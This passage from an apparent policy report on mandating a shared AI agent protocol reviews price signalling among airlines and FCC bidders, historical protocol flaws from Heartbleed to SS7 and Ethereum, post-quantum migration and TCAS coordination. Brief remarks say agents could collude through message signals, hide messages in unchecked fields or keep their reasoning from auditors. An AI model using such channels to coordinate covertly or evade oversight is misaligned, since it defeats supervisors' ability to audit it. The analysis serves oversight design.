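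The Department of Justice's *United States v. Airline Tariff Publishing Company, et al* (1994) sets out the government's account of the scheme, though the case never went to trial. Each filing gave a fare code, an amount, the ticket's rules and its routing. It could also carry up to two footnotes, each identified by a short code called a footnote designator. A footnote might state a first ticket date, when the fare would go on sale, or a last ticket date, when it would end.

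Airlines didn't have to keep to these dates. A carrier that wanted higher fares would file them with a first ticket date in the future. Nobody could buy at the new price yet, so the carrier lost no sales by proposing it. Rivals could accept by filing the same increase with the same date, or counter with a different one. Carriers marked a group of fares as a package by giving them a common designator. If they needed more time to agree, they postponed the date, and a Continental employee wrote that they could do so "until we have the full cooperation" of the others.

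Discounts ended in a similar way. In April 1989, American was offering discount fares between Dallas and Chicago on a few flights a day, and Delta extended the discount to all of its own flights. American matched Delta, but with a last ticket date only days away, and also filed a version limited to two flights. At the same time, it filed the same fares between Dallas and Atlanta, both Delta hubs, with the same designator and end date. Delta replaced its wider discount with one limited to two flights. American then dropped the Atlanta fares before their stated end date. For many travellers, the price of a round trip between Dallas and Chicago rose by as much as $138.

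The format made the punishment easy to recognise because a matching designator showed that a fare cut was punitive. Without one, a rival facing thousands of routes and daily changes might have mistaken the cut for an ordinary attempt to win customers and answered with cuts of its own.

The public could see the fares but not the messages the airlines exchanged through them. Travel agents' screens showed one route at a time and left out the designators, while the airlines ran programs that sorted all the filings into daily reports. The dates were also of little use to customers because they were wrong 54% of the time.

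Government lawyers identified more than fifty agreements. Baker, the government's expert, estimated that one of them had cost travellers at least $11 million on 29 of the 400 routes it affected. The Los Angeles Times' *Six Airlines Settle Suit Over Fares* (1994) put the total cost at up to $1.9 billion between 1988 and 1992, while MLex's *US DOJ reaches antitrust settlement with United, American, Alaska airlines* (1994) put it at over $1 billion. Domestic air travel was a $40 billion-a-year industry, so even the larger figure is about 1% of sales over the period. The airlines did not admit wrongdoing. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that they agreed to settle a separate class action for $458 million, mostly in discount coupons, and said they wanted to avoid a long trial.

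### Restricting the fields

United and USAir settled the day they were sued, and ATP and the other six airlines settled in March 1994. ATP stayed in business, but the settlement restricted what a fare filing could contain.

| Part of a filing | Use that the government alleged or feared | Rule under the settlement |
|---|---|---|
| First ticket date | Proposing an increase before anyone could buy at that price | Banned |
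| Last ticket date | Offering to end a discount | Allowed for sales advertised to the public, and for matching a rival's sale |
| Footnote designator | Linking fares into a package or a threat | No duplicate or empty footnotes |
| Fare code | Addressing a message to a particular rival | Only the fare class and the terms of the ticket |
| The fare itself | Announcing a plan through a fare that nobody would buy | Banned if signalling is its only purpose |

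The settlement reduced the formula's N one field at a time. It also made the remaining signals riskier to send, because an airline that wanted to propose a higher fare now had to offer it for sale and could lose customers.

The Department of Justice believed these provisions were enough to prevent further violations. A magazine editor told the Los Angeles Times that the airlines soon got around the provisions by raising fares at the weekend, when few people were booking, and cancelling the increase by Monday if their rivals hadn't followed.

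Ten years later the government accused American of breaking the settlement by using a field that the settlement still allowed, the travel date. American had published fares with stricter advance-purchase rules that applied only to travel after some future date. The date meant little to customers, but it let American propose the stricter rules with less risk of losing passengers. The company paid $3 million to settle, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Settles Civil Contempt Claim Against American Airlines Inc* (2004). Officials had warned in their 1994 statement that airlines might use travel dates to coordinate fares, but a complete ban would have prevented an airline from selling winter tickets in the summer.

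Miller (2010), in *Did the Airline Tariff Publishing Case Reduce Collusion?*, compared parts of the market that the case was more and less likely to affect. Prices fell during the investigation and rose again after the settlement. They also came to depend less on whether the same airlines met on many routes, which gives each airline more places to punish the others, but this link later recovered. She concluded that the case had "at best a temporary effect" on collusion. A likely explanation is that the settlement took away a convenient way of negotiating but left the airlines able to see each other's current fares and retaliate. However, the comparison doesn't measure collusion directly, and prices might have been higher still without the settlement.

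The common format helped investigators, who could put all the carriers' dated filings side by side and follow an offer through to its acceptance. Baker thought the airlines had probably conveyed more by computer than conspirators would in a hotel room. But the investigation took three years, and the government supported its reading of the filings with the airlines' internal papers, including a note in which a Delta employee called American's Atlanta fares an "obvious retaliation". An A2A message log would give an auditor the equivalent of the filings but not of the employee's note, since A2A doesn't expose an agent's reasoning to outsiders.

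### The last three digits of a bid

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) began auctioning radio licences in 1994. It sold many licences at once over a series of rounds, and after each round it published every bid and the bidder's name. The auction ended when nobody wanted to raise a bid on any licence.

*Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Cramton and Schwartz, 1999) studies an auction that ran from August 1996 to January 1997, in which 153 bidders competed for 1,479 licences in 493 local markets. Bids often ran into the millions of dollars, and bidders could enter any whole-dollar amount above the minimum. They could use the last three digits to give the official number of any market at almost no cost, since those digits were worth less than $1,000. Three digits allow 1,000 values, or about ten bits of information per bid.

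USWest and McLeod were competing for Rochester, Minnesota (market 378). In round 59 USWest bid $313,378 for Waterloo, Iowa, where McLeod had held the top bid of $287,000 since round 24. McLeod had to bid $345,000 to get Waterloo back. It went on bidding for Rochester, so in round 64 USWest bid $62,378 for Marshalltown, another Iowa market that McLeod held, and raised its bid for Rochester. McLeod gave up on Rochester. USWest had punished a rival in one market for competing in another, as American did with its Atlanta fares.

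Cramton and Schwartz searched all 23,157 bids and confirmed 37 bouts of retaliation. The bidder used market numbers as a code in 23 of them, and 12 of these succeeded, meaning that the bidder soon won the licence it wanted. Of the 14 without any code, 7 succeeded. The sample is small, but it suggests that the code added little. A company that was suddenly outbid in a quiet market could often work out why without it.

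Only six bidders signalled regularly, but they won about 40% of the spectrum, measured by the population it covered. The direct losses seem small. Cramton and Schwartz estimated that the government lost $12 million to $18 million on the licences won by signalling, in an auction that raised over $2 billion. They suspected that the threat of retaliation did more damage by discouraging competition elsewhere. After allowing for differences between markets, the six signallers paid $3.06 per person covered on the two blocks open to large companies, about 31% less than the $4.41 other bidders paid. On the third block, which the FCC had reserved for small firms and where competition was stiffer, the gap was about 16%.

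These companies may have had other advantages that explain part of the discount. The evidence of signalling is also circumstantial, and Cramton and Schwartz made no claims about what any bidder intended.

### A menu of bids

The bidder High Plains complained to the FCC that its rival Mercury was sending messages in its bids, and in 1997 the FCC moved to fine Mercury $650,000. The FCC also introduced click-box bidding, in which bidders choose from a short menu of amounts, typically nine, and can no longer pick the final digits. A choice among nine amounts can carry about three bits, but signaling this way can be expensive, unlike signaling with the final digits, because the top option was usually 80% to 90% above the standing bid.

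In 2008 the FCC went further and hid the bidders' identities until the auction ended. *Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Bajari and Yeo, 2008) compared four large auctions held under different rules.

| Auction | Choice of bid | Identities during the auction | Bids above the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| C block, 1995–96 | Free | Public | 48.7% |
| Auction 35, 2000–01 | Menu of nine | Public | 1.1% |
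| AWS-1, 2006 | Menu of nine | Public | 1.5% |
| 700 MHz, 2008 | Menu of one to three | Hidden | 0.03% |

Part of the fall is automatic, because a bidder whose menu has only one amount can't bid above the minimum. Many of the early bids above the minimum were also probably innocent. In the 1996–97 auction, 1,551 bids ended in the digit 1, which Cramton and Schwartz interpreted as attempts to beat another bid in the same round by a dollar.

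Retaliation was harder for the new rules to prevent because it doesn't need special digits, and it continued under click-box bidding. In the 2006 auction, Cavalier Wireless bid on a Hawaii licence where T-Mobile had been the top bidder since round 55. T-Mobile immediately took back Hawaii and made its only bid of the whole auction on Columbia, Missouri, where Cavalier had been ahead. Cavalier reclaimed Columbia and never bid on Hawaii again. The menu had limited the size of T-Mobile's bids but not its choice of licence, which the FCC couldn't take away without ceasing to hold an auction. With 1,122 licences on offer, that choice could itself carry about ten bits.

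Hiding bidders' identities seems to have helped more. By their strictest definition, Bajari and Yeo counted 38 bouts of retaliation in the 2006 auction and 17 in 2008, even though bidders made more than twice as many bids in 2008. By their loosest definition, the count fell only from 317 to 275. They warned that the licences, bidders and minimum prices also differed between the auctions, so the rules may not explain the whole decline.

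MetroPCS opposed anonymous bidding, arguing that small firms needed to know who else was bidding because this reassured their lenders about what a licence was worth. Cramton, who had documented the earlier signals, wrote to the FCC on behalf of AT&T that anonymous bidding would make the auction less efficient. In 2006, the FCC had considered hiding identities but decided to keep them public if a measure of competition reached 3. The measure was 3.04, so identities stayed public.

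### Who gets to see the records

The auction records were even more useful to outsiders than the airline filings, because anyone could obtain them. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, described how the analyst Gregory Rose later applied Cramton and Schwartz's method to more than 16,000 bids from the 2006 auction. But even with a uniform record, detection still required human judgment. Cramton and Schwartz's program flagged 559 possible cases of retaliation from round 40 onwards, and they had to examine each one to judge the bidder's intent, rejecting most of them. They also set aside another 1,397 from earlier rounds, when it was too soon to tell who really wanted which licence.

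The published record helped the colluders too, since a bidder could retaliate only if it knew who had outbid it. In 2008 the FCC addressed this by showing bidders only the highest bid on each licence during the auction and releasing the rest afterward. It still collected the same information as before. The airline settlement had a milder rule of the same kind, which barred ATP from showing airlines fare changes before sending them to the reservation systems.

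A mandate for agents could likewise require complete logs for a supervisor while limiting what competitors' agents see of each other's dealings in real time. This would be easiest in a closed market such as an auction, where one body controls what everyone sees. It would be harder for hotels, which have to quote prices to anyone who asks, because under an open protocol a rival's agent can request a quote as easily as a traveller's can.

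## Past flaws in protocols that everyone shared

The web, Wi-Fi and the telephone network each run on protocols that nearly everyone shares, and researchers have found serious flaws in all of them. The variance model included only the number of agents a flaw affects, but the damage also depends on how long the flaw remains unfixed, which has ranged from hours to decades. The location of the mistake explains much of that difference.

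### Heartbleed: a bug in one library

Websites use a protocol called TLS to encrypt their traffic and prove their identity. In 2014 many of them used the same free software library for this, OpenSSL. TLS has an optional "heartbeat", in which one computer sends a short piece of data and the other returns it to show that it is still there. The request includes the data's length, which OpenSSL didn't check. An attacker could send one byte, claim to have sent 64,000, and get back the byte plus whatever was next to it in the server's memory. That might include a password, or the private key the site uses to prove its identity.

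The flaw was in OpenSSL's code, not in the specification, which requires software to ignore such a request. Other popular TLS libraries either did so or didn't support heartbeats. Microsoft's web server, which has its own TLS code, was not affected. In *The Matter of Heartbleed*, Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues estimated that the bug exposed between 24% and 55% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular, including at least 44 of the top 100. It also affected mail servers, printers, security cameras and a sales system for pizza shops. The faulty code had been in released versions for just over two years when the OpenSSL project announced the bug on 7 April 2014.

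The fix was a single length check. After 22 hours only five of the top 100 sites were still vulnerable, and after 48 hours none were. Two days after the announcement, though, Durumeric and colleagues estimated that 2.0 million servers were still vulnerable, and found that 11% of the encrypted sites in the top million were. Progress nearly stopped after two weeks, and 3.1% of those sites remained vulnerable in early June. Traffic recorded at four sites showed no sign of exploitation before the announcement, but attempts began within a day of it and eventually came from almost 700 sources.

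Installing the Heartbleed fix didn't protect sites whose keys had already been stolen. They also had to create a new key, get a new certificate for it, and revoke the old certificate so that browsers would stop accepting it. Of the sites still vulnerable after two days, 73% had installed the fix within a month, but only 10% had replaced their certificates. One in seven of those that did kept the old key, so anyone who had stolen it could still use it. These sites were slow to begin with, but *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed* (2014) found similar neglect across the top million sites. Three weeks after the announcement, over 73% of the vulnerable certificates had not been reissued and over 87% had not been revoked. A project page for the same research, *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations* (2014), warned that a fifth of the unrevoked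 certificates would stay valid for two years or more. If a common agent library leaked the keys that sign Agent Cards, operators would have to take the same steps after updating, and many would probably skip them.

The concentration of vulnerable servers helped with the repair in one respect. Ten networks, nearly all of them hosting companies, held more than half of these servers. When a few of those networks updated their machines in late April, the vulnerable share of all encrypted web servers fell from 4.6% to 2.6% in a day. Durumeric and colleagues wrote to the operators of the remaining vulnerable servers in two waves, so that they could compare operators they had contacted with those they hadn't. The letters raised the rate of patching by 47%. A regulator who knew which companies ran the mandated library could notify them on the day a flaw was disclosed.

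Heartbleed also suggests that a popular standard may not attract enough reviewers. OpenSSL had one full-time developer at the time, although much of the web depended on it. Companies began to pay for its upkeep only after the bug was disclosed. Google and the OpenBSD project each responded by starting their own version of the library, so part of the remedy was a wider choice of implementations.

### Wi-Fi: a mistake in the specification

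The WPA2 standard secured nearly all protected Wi-Fi networks in 2017. When a phone joins a WPA2 network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a fresh encryption key. The phone installs the key when it receives the third message and confirms with the fourth. If the fourth is lost, the access point sends the third again. According to *KRACK*, a set of technical notes on the flaw, the phone then installs the same key a second time and resets its packet counter to the starting value.

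The counter ensures that the phone never encrypts two packets the same way. For each packet, the phone combines the key and the counter to produce a stream of random-looking bits, k, and adds it to the packet bit by bit. If the counter repeats, so does k. For two packets p₁ and p₂, an eavesdropper then sees p₁ ⊕ k and p₂ ⊕ k, where ⊕ is addition without carrying. Adding these removes k and leaves p₁ ⊕ p₂, so anyone who can guess one packet can read the other. An attacker within radio range could make the counter repeat by blocking the fourth message.

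*Key Reinstallation* (Piessens and Vanhoef, 2017) showed that the flaw was in the protocol itself and affected most devices that used it. Vanhoef's conference slides, *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (2017), noted that nobody had found an attack on the standard other than password guessing in over a decade, and that researchers had proved two parts of it secure. One proof showed that the key stays secret and the other that the encryption works. Both proofs were correct, and the attack contradicts neither, because it never reveals the key and the proofs didn't cover when a device should install it.

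Software that followed the standard closely could be more vulnerable than software that didn't. Windows and Apple's iOS broke the rules by rejecting a repeated third message, which protected them from the main attack but not from a related one on the key for broadcast traffic. Some versions of Linux and Android were the most vulnerable because they wiped the key from memory after installing it, as the standard suggested, and then installed an all-zero key the second time. A regulator who tested products for conformity would have failed the safer ones. The same kind of test might have caught Heartbleed, though, because OpenSSL broke the heartbeat rule.

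The fix was a small change that stopped a device from resetting its counter when it installed a key it already had. Patched devices still worked with unpatched ones, so nobody had to coordinate a switch. Vanhoef and Piessens warned some manufacturers in July 2017 and published in October. Microsoft had its fix ready by then, and Apple and Google followed within weeks. But many older phones and household gadgets never get updates. It is hard to say how many remain vulnerable, because researchers can't scan home Wi-Fi devices over the Internet as they scanned web servers. In 2021 Vanhoef published more design flaws in Wi-Fi, some dating back to the original 1997 standard.

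### SS7: an assumption that outlived its network

Telephone companies use Signalling System No. 7, or SS7, to set up calls, deliver text messages and find travelling subscribers. Engineers designed it in the 1970s for a small group of national phone companies that trusted one another, and it doesn't authenticate the sender of a message. Deregulation and mobile roaming later brought in hundreds of operators, some of which sell access to third parties.

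Someone with access to SS7 can tell a subscriber's home network that her phone has arrived on a different network. The home network updates its records and starts sending her calls and texts there, as it would for a real traveller. The software is working correctly and every message is valid. The attacker is a compliant adversary, who obeys the protocol's rules and exploits what they leave out. At a conference in Hamburg in December 2014, the German researchers Tobias Engel and Karsten Nohl demonstrated how to track phones and intercept calls this way. In early 2017, thieves who already had the passwords of some German bank customers used SS7 to redirect the security codes that the banks sent by text, and emptied their accounts.

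In principle the flaw exposed every subscriber of every network that exchanged SS7 messages, billions of people in all, and there was no patch to install. An operator that refused unauthenticated messages would cut its customers off from every network that couldn't yet authenticate, so no operator had a reason to go first. Operators instead filtered messages at the edges of their networks. The easiest messages to block are those that should never come from outside. Others are legitimate only from a visitor's home network, so the filter has to check who sent them. Location updates are harder because genuine and false ones look the same. The filter can only check whether the reported location is plausible, for example whether a phone that was in Munich half an hour ago could now be in Jakarta.

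The successor protocol for 4G still relied on much of the same trust between operators. 5G added gateways that authenticate traffic between networks, but operators still run SS7 for older phones and for partners abroad. More than a decade after the Hamburg demonstrations, the flaws are still not fully fixed.

A2A is better placed than SS7 because it requires a credential check on every request. But a valid credential only establishes who is calling. If a travel agency's agent claims that a customer has approved a payment, the hotel's agent has no standard way to confirm it. If agents get used to accepting such claims, a later version that demanded proof would break bookings with everyone who hadn't upgraded. An assumption like this gets harder to correct as a protocol connects more agents, so anyone who mandates one should settle questions of trust before every agent has to use it.

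### Ethereum: one specification, several programs

Ethereum, a blockchain network, has one shared protocol but aims not to depend on a single implementation of it. Tens of thousands of computers keep copies of the same ledger. Operators called validators deposit money and vote on each new block of transactions, and a block becomes final once validators holding two-thirds of the deposits support it. Each operator runs two programs, called clients, one for transactions and one for voting, and can choose from at least five of each. Separate teams write the clients from the same specifications.

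The two-thirds rule makes the market share of each client a safety question.

| Share of validators on the faulty client | If the client stops voting | If the client accepts an invalid block |
|---|---|---|
| Under one-third | The network goes on finalising blocks | The others reject the block and carry on |
| One-third to two-thirds | Finality pauses | Finality pauses, as neither side has enough votes |
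| Over two-thirds | Finality pauses | The network can finalise an invalid chain |

On 4 December 2025, the day after an Ethereum upgrade called Fusaka, nearly every computer running the voting client Prysm became overloaded. These machines had received some out-of-date votes, and Prysm rebuilt an old state of the ledger to check each one, sometimes running hundreds of rebuilds at once. According to Prysm's *Mainnet postmortems*, participation in voting fell to 75%, and 248 of 1,344 blocks went missing over about four and a half hours. Validators lost roughly 382 ether, Ethereum's currency, in rewards. Less than two hours after the trouble began, the team announced a workaround that operators could apply by changing a setting. The network kept finalising blocks throughout, but it would have stopped if more than a third of the validators had been using Prysm.

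Five days later BuilderNet, a service that assembles blocks for validators, missed a rule change because one of its software components was out of date. It produced invalid blocks, which the rest of the network rejected. It restored full service in 55 minutes (BuilderNet, 2025).

The network fared worse in May 2023, when old votes overloaded two clients, Prysm and Teku, at once. Participation fell to 40% on the first day and 31% on the next. Finality stopped for about 25 minutes and then for about an hour, recovering both times without intervention. Lighthouse, another voting client, kept working because it dropped the old votes. The Prysm team conceded that dropping them was the better choice in this case, but noted that it could have caused problems if the network had split into rival chains. Having clients that took each approach helped because developers couldn't have known in advance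 which one they would need.

Separate teams can also make the same mistake, as Knight and Leveson's students did. In February 2025 developers rehearsed an upgrade on Holesky, an Ethereum test network where no real money was at stake. Three transaction clients, Geth, Nethermind and Besu, were all configured with the wrong address for an important contract. As a result, most validators backed an invalid block, and the network took about two weeks to resume finalising blocks. Clients that use the same networking library are also less independent than they look. *Ethereum Gossipsub Bug Reveals Security Risks Beyond Consensus* (Smith, 2026) reports a bug, found with the help of AI, that let an attacker remotely crash machines through gossipsub, the messaging layer that spreads votes and blocks.

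Variety among clients also takes effort to maintain. By 12 December 2025, Lighthouse may have held more than 56% of the network, which the Prysm team listed among the things that had gone wrong. Another eleven percentage points would take it past two-thirds. Operators who leave a client after a failure tend to move to the leading one, so even a harmless failure of a small client can make a harmful failure of the largest one more likely.

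Maintaining several clients also takes a lot of work, because each one needs people who can handle vulnerability reports. Kanchan Kaur of the software company Consensys wrote that the Teku team gets about 100 such reports in a typical year, and that the number has climbed sharply as AI has improved at finding flaws (EconoTimes, *Consensys Plans Post-Quantum and AI Defense Push for Ethereum Clients*, 2026). On the other hand, when one client has a flaw, only the operators who run it need to install a fix quickly. *Open-Source Ethereum Execution Client Hyperledger Besu Resolves Security Vulnerability* (Faridi, 2026) describes flaws in Besu that could have made the machines running it unstable. The developers released a fix on 27 July 2026 and withheld the technical details until 14 August.

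Having several implementations of A2A would limit the damage when one of them crashes, but users would still notice the failure, unlike on Ethereum. Ethereum's validators all do the same job, so when a quarter of them stop, the rest can cover for them. A traveller's agent, however, needs one particular hotel's agent. If a quarter of the hotels' agents crash, a quarter of the bookings fail, and the other hotels can't complete them.

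### Changing a protocol that is already in use

Some flaws can only be fixed with a new version of the protocol, and equipment that nobody considered can delay it. Engineers spent more than four years on TLS 1.3, which came out in August 2018. Part of the delay came from firewalls and filters that many companies and schools use to inspect passing traffic. Some of this equipment cut off any TLS traffic that didn't look like the versions it was built to handle, even though TLS had always let the two sides negotiate a version. When Google turned on a draft of TLS 1.3 in Chrome in early 2017, laptops in a Maryland school district lost their connections behind one filtering product, and Google turned the feature off again.

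The designers made TLS 1.3 connections look like version 1.2 by putting 1.2 in the old version field and the real version in a separate extension. A connection can also include a made-up session identifier and a leftover message with no function, because inspection equipment is built to look for them. To keep the problem from recurring, Chrome began inserting random, meaningless values into its connection requests. Equipment that can't handle unfamiliar values now fails immediately, while its maker can still fix it, instead of years later when a new version arrives.

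Gateways that inspect agents' messages would be the same kind of equipment. If a law required companies to inspect A2A traffic, and their gateways rejected any field they didn't recognise, the gateways would block every security fix that added a field until they were updated. A mandate could require gateways to let unknown fields through, which would make the protocol easier to fix, but those fields could then carry hidden messages, which would weaken oversight somewhat.

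### Swapping the algorithms

Algorithm agility is the ability to replace a protocol's cryptographic algorithms without replacing the protocol. Russ Housley gives the standard advice in *Guidelines for Cryptographic Algorithm Agility and Selecting Mandatory-to-Implement Algorithms*, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2015 as RFC 7696. He recommends that messages carry a label identifying the algorithm, that all implementations share at least one algorithm so that any two can communicate, and that the list of required algorithms be easy to update separately from the protocol. He also warns against tying a protocol's details to a single set of algorithms, because those algorithms may prove to be a mistake, or the protocol may succeed and outlive them.

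When a protocol lets two sides negotiate which algorithms to use, an attacker in the middle may be able to push them towards the weakest option both still accept, so the protocol has to protect the negotiation too. In 2015 researchers attacked TLS this way, using deliberately weak ciphers that US export rules had required in the 1990s and that many servers still supported. Old algorithms linger because removing one breaks connections for anyone who still depends on it, and rarely used code gets little testing. WireGuard, a protocol for private networks, avoids negotiation by using one fixed set of algorithms. If one of them fails, everybody has to move to a new version. This design is simpler to review, but it depends on everybody upgrading promptly.

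On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other agencies announced that American AI companies had reported discoveries affecting some of the cryptography in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but called for quick upgrades. Three days later, *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that each company had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They recommended moving to the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards institute. These standards rest on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. Both companies plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they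 had planned.

Outsiders have tried to work out what broke. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) noticed that the NSA's list of algorithms to look for includes the 256-bit elliptic curves that secure most web connections, but not larger curves or RSA, an older method. He concluded that the 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, Hurst (2026) was less sure, because the agency's earlier guidance already preferred the larger curves and RSA, but he gave much the same advice.

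If Valsorda is right, variety among agent protocols would have given little protection. A2A encrypts its traffic with TLS, and rival protocols that also use TLS depend on the same curves. The sample Agent Card signature in the A2A specification also uses one of these curves. In the variance model, the correlation ρ for this kind of flaw is close to 1.

One remedy is a hybrid key exchange, in which two computers run an old method and a post-quantum one side by side and mix the results into a single key. An attacker has to break both methods to read the traffic. If each method had an independent 5% chance of failing, the connection would have a 0.25% chance of failing. Merely supporting two protocols instead increases an agent's exposure, because a flaw in either one leaves it vulnerable.

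The years of obstruction matter now partly because hybrid key exchange, though already widely available, is available only for TLS 1.3. In an advisory, the NSA tells operators to move to TLS 1.3 and deal with equipment they can't update, according to Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. Moving quickly matters most for data that must stay secret for a long time, because an eavesdropper can record traffic today and decrypt it once an attack becomes practical.

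Signatures are harder to replace. A root is the master certificate from which others derive their authority. Hurst explained that if an attacker can forge certificates under an old root, every client that still trusts that root is at risk, even if the client has already added the new one. Adding post-quantum signatures to Agent Cards would therefore protect nobody until clients stopped accepting the old kind, and each client that did so would lose contact with the agents that hadn't upgraded. SS7 operators face a similar choice.

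The replacements could also fail. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that in July 2026, researchers using an AI model significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme meant for the post-quantum era. No live system used HAWK. Otto wrote that in the week of the advisory, the company also published work that left it "somewhat less confident" about the long-run mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the two main new standards, though the method doesn't break either in practice. Both standards rely on lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, so a rapid move to them replaces one shared foundation with another. NIST has also standardised a slower signature scheme that doesn't use lattices. Software that can already switch to it would be better prepared if the lattice-based schemes were broken.

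### One fix for everyone

The best argument for a common standard is that experts have to repair it only once. Heartbleed needed one correction to one library, and the Wi-Fi fix was a single rule that every manufacturer could apply. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), published in December, eight companies including Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google and Microsoft backed the government's call to adopt the NIST standards as soon as possible. Because much of the world's web traffic passes through their browsers and servers, they can upgrade a large part of it without waiting for anyone else. If four agent protocols each had their own cryptography, four groups would each have to find the flaw, design a replacement and test it.

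But a fix that is written once still has to be installed everywhere. In 2008 the US government told its agencies to sign their Internet address records, using a standard called DNSSEC, by December 2009. The agencies had guidance and a pilot to practise on, but Hurst points out that almost seventeen years after the deadline, a public scan still finds federal domains without signatures. The executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 moved the federal deadline for the post-quantum transition from 2035 to 2030, but a device can't meet the new deadline if it needs an update and its maker never provided a way to install one.

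A repair to shared software can also introduce a flaw for everyone who uses it. A maintainer of Debian, a popular version of Linux, once removed some lines from its copy of OpenSSL because a testing tool had flagged them. The change left Debian machines with only a few hundred thousand possible keys, few enough for an attacker to list them all. Nobody noticed for almost two years. When the news came out in 2008, every affected user had to generate new keys. Durumeric and colleagues found that these users patched somewhat more slowly than those affected by Heartbleed.

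How quickly a flaw in agents gets fixed would depend largely on who runs the software. A few cloud companies could update most hosted agents in days, as the top 100 websites did with Heartbleed, while agents inside cars or hotel switchboards might wait for years. The legal form of a mandate would also affect how quickly it could be changed. The NSA had long advised against hybrid key exchange, and according to Valsorda it reversed that position in the December advisory because hybrids were the quickest fix available. It could do this in a single document because its earlier position was advice and not a statute.

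## Past cases of governments requiring one standard

Governments have required machines to use a common standard before, for reasons ranging from preventing collisions to saving money on computers. Aviation is the closest precedent for agents that must coordinate, because the machines on two aircraft have to do so within seconds, too quickly for anyone to check the result.

### How two aircraft agree

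Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), a last resort for when air traffic control has failed to keep two aircraft apart. The type on airliners, TCAS II, tells pilots to climb, descend or level off. If both aircraft carry it, the two units coordinate so that they don't send both crews the same way.

Engineers first tried designs in which each aircraft would act alone. These proved impractical, partly because aircraft need a reliable link between them to choose compatible escape manoeuvres, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Introduction to TCAS II Version 7.1*.

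A TCAS unit sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with their altitude. From the replies it works out each aircraft's distance and closing speed, and from those the time left before the two are closest, called tau:

tau = distance ÷ closing speed.

Two airliners flying head-on at a combined 900 knots close one nautical mile every four seconds. Above 20,000 feet, each aircraft's collision-avoidance unit alerts its crew to the other aircraft when tau, the estimated time to closest approach, falls to 48 seconds, or 12 nautical miles at this speed. At 35 seconds, or just under nine nautical miles, the unit issues an instruction called a resolution advisory.

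Before choosing a direction, the unit checks whether the other aircraft has already announced one. If it has, the unit takes the opposite direction. If not, the unit chooses based on the positions and speeds of the two aircraft, then sends a message that bars the other unit from choosing the same direction. Usually one unit detects the threat slightly earlier, and the second responds to its choice. If both choose the same direction at the same moment, the aircraft with the higher address, a unique number assigned in advance, reverses its choice. Both units repeat their messages every second until the advisory ends.

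A2A has no equivalent of this last rule. It lets two agents exchange proposals but doesn't determine which should give way. The TCAS standard covers how aircraft decide as well as how they communicate. Four American companies make the equipment. Their products differ slightly but all contain the same collision avoidance logic, according to the *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, Europe's air traffic organisation.

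### Testing before the mandate

In 1982 Piedmont Airlines flew a TCAS prototype for about 900 hours on scheduled flights, with the display hidden from the pilots so that observers could see what it would have advised without anybody acting on it. In a second trial, in 1987, pilots could see the display and follow its advice.

Between the two trials, an airliner and a small private plane collided over Cerritos, California, killing 82 people. Congress then required TCAS II on some aircraft, and the FAA gave passenger aircraft with more than 30 seats until the end of 1991 to comply. Congress later extended that deadline by two years. Europe phased in its own requirement in 2000 and 2005.

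The designers of TCAS had made early adoption worthwhile by having the system work with transponders that most aircraft already had. Some earlier systems protected an aircraft only against others with the same equipment. EUROCONTROL estimates that fitting TCAS reduces an aircraft's own collision risk more than threefold, regardless of what other aircraft carry. By contrast, an agent that adopts a communication protocol gains nothing until others support it or somebody builds a gateway.

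### How much safer TCAS made flying

Safety engineers measure the benefit with a risk ratio:

risk ratio = risk of collision with the system ÷ risk of collision without it.

EUROCONTROL estimates that the current version of TCAS II, 7.1, reduces collision risk to 4.9% of what it would be without the system. An earlier safety study described by the FAA found that there would be less than a tenth as many near mid-air collisions with TCAS as without it. Both figures include cases in which TCAS itself creates a danger, for instance by sending an aircraft towards another that it would have missed.

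These figures come from models, because real collisions are too rare to measure such a change directly. The 4.9% also covers only the decision logic, not faults in tracking. Pilots matter more than any other factor, and radar recordings from Europe suggest they followed only 55% of initial advisories correctly within eight seconds. About 1.4% of flights in the busiest part of European airspace had TCAS out of service. In 2006 two aircraft fitted with TCAS collided over Brazil, killing 154 people, because one crew didn't know its transponder had stopped working.

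It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the common protocol. In EUROCONTROL's recordings, both aircraft received advisories in only 16% of encounters. In the rest, only one aircraft manoeuvred, so there was nothing to coordinate. Detecting the other aircraft may therefore account for much of the gain, though coordination is essential when both crews react.

### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was watching the whole area on two screens ten feet apart, and maintenance work had disabled his telephones and part of his warning system. The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* reconstructs the last minute before the planes collided.

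| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:49 | The controller tells the Russian crew to descend |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS tells the Russian crew to climb and the DHL crew to descend |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his instruction to descend |
| 21:35:19 | The DHL crew reports its descent, but the controller is busy at the other screen |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS tells the Russian crew to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide |

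All 71 people on board the two aircraft died. The TCAS units had correctly coordinated opposite directions for the two planes. The Russian copilot had pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb, but the commander had answered that the controller was guiding them down.

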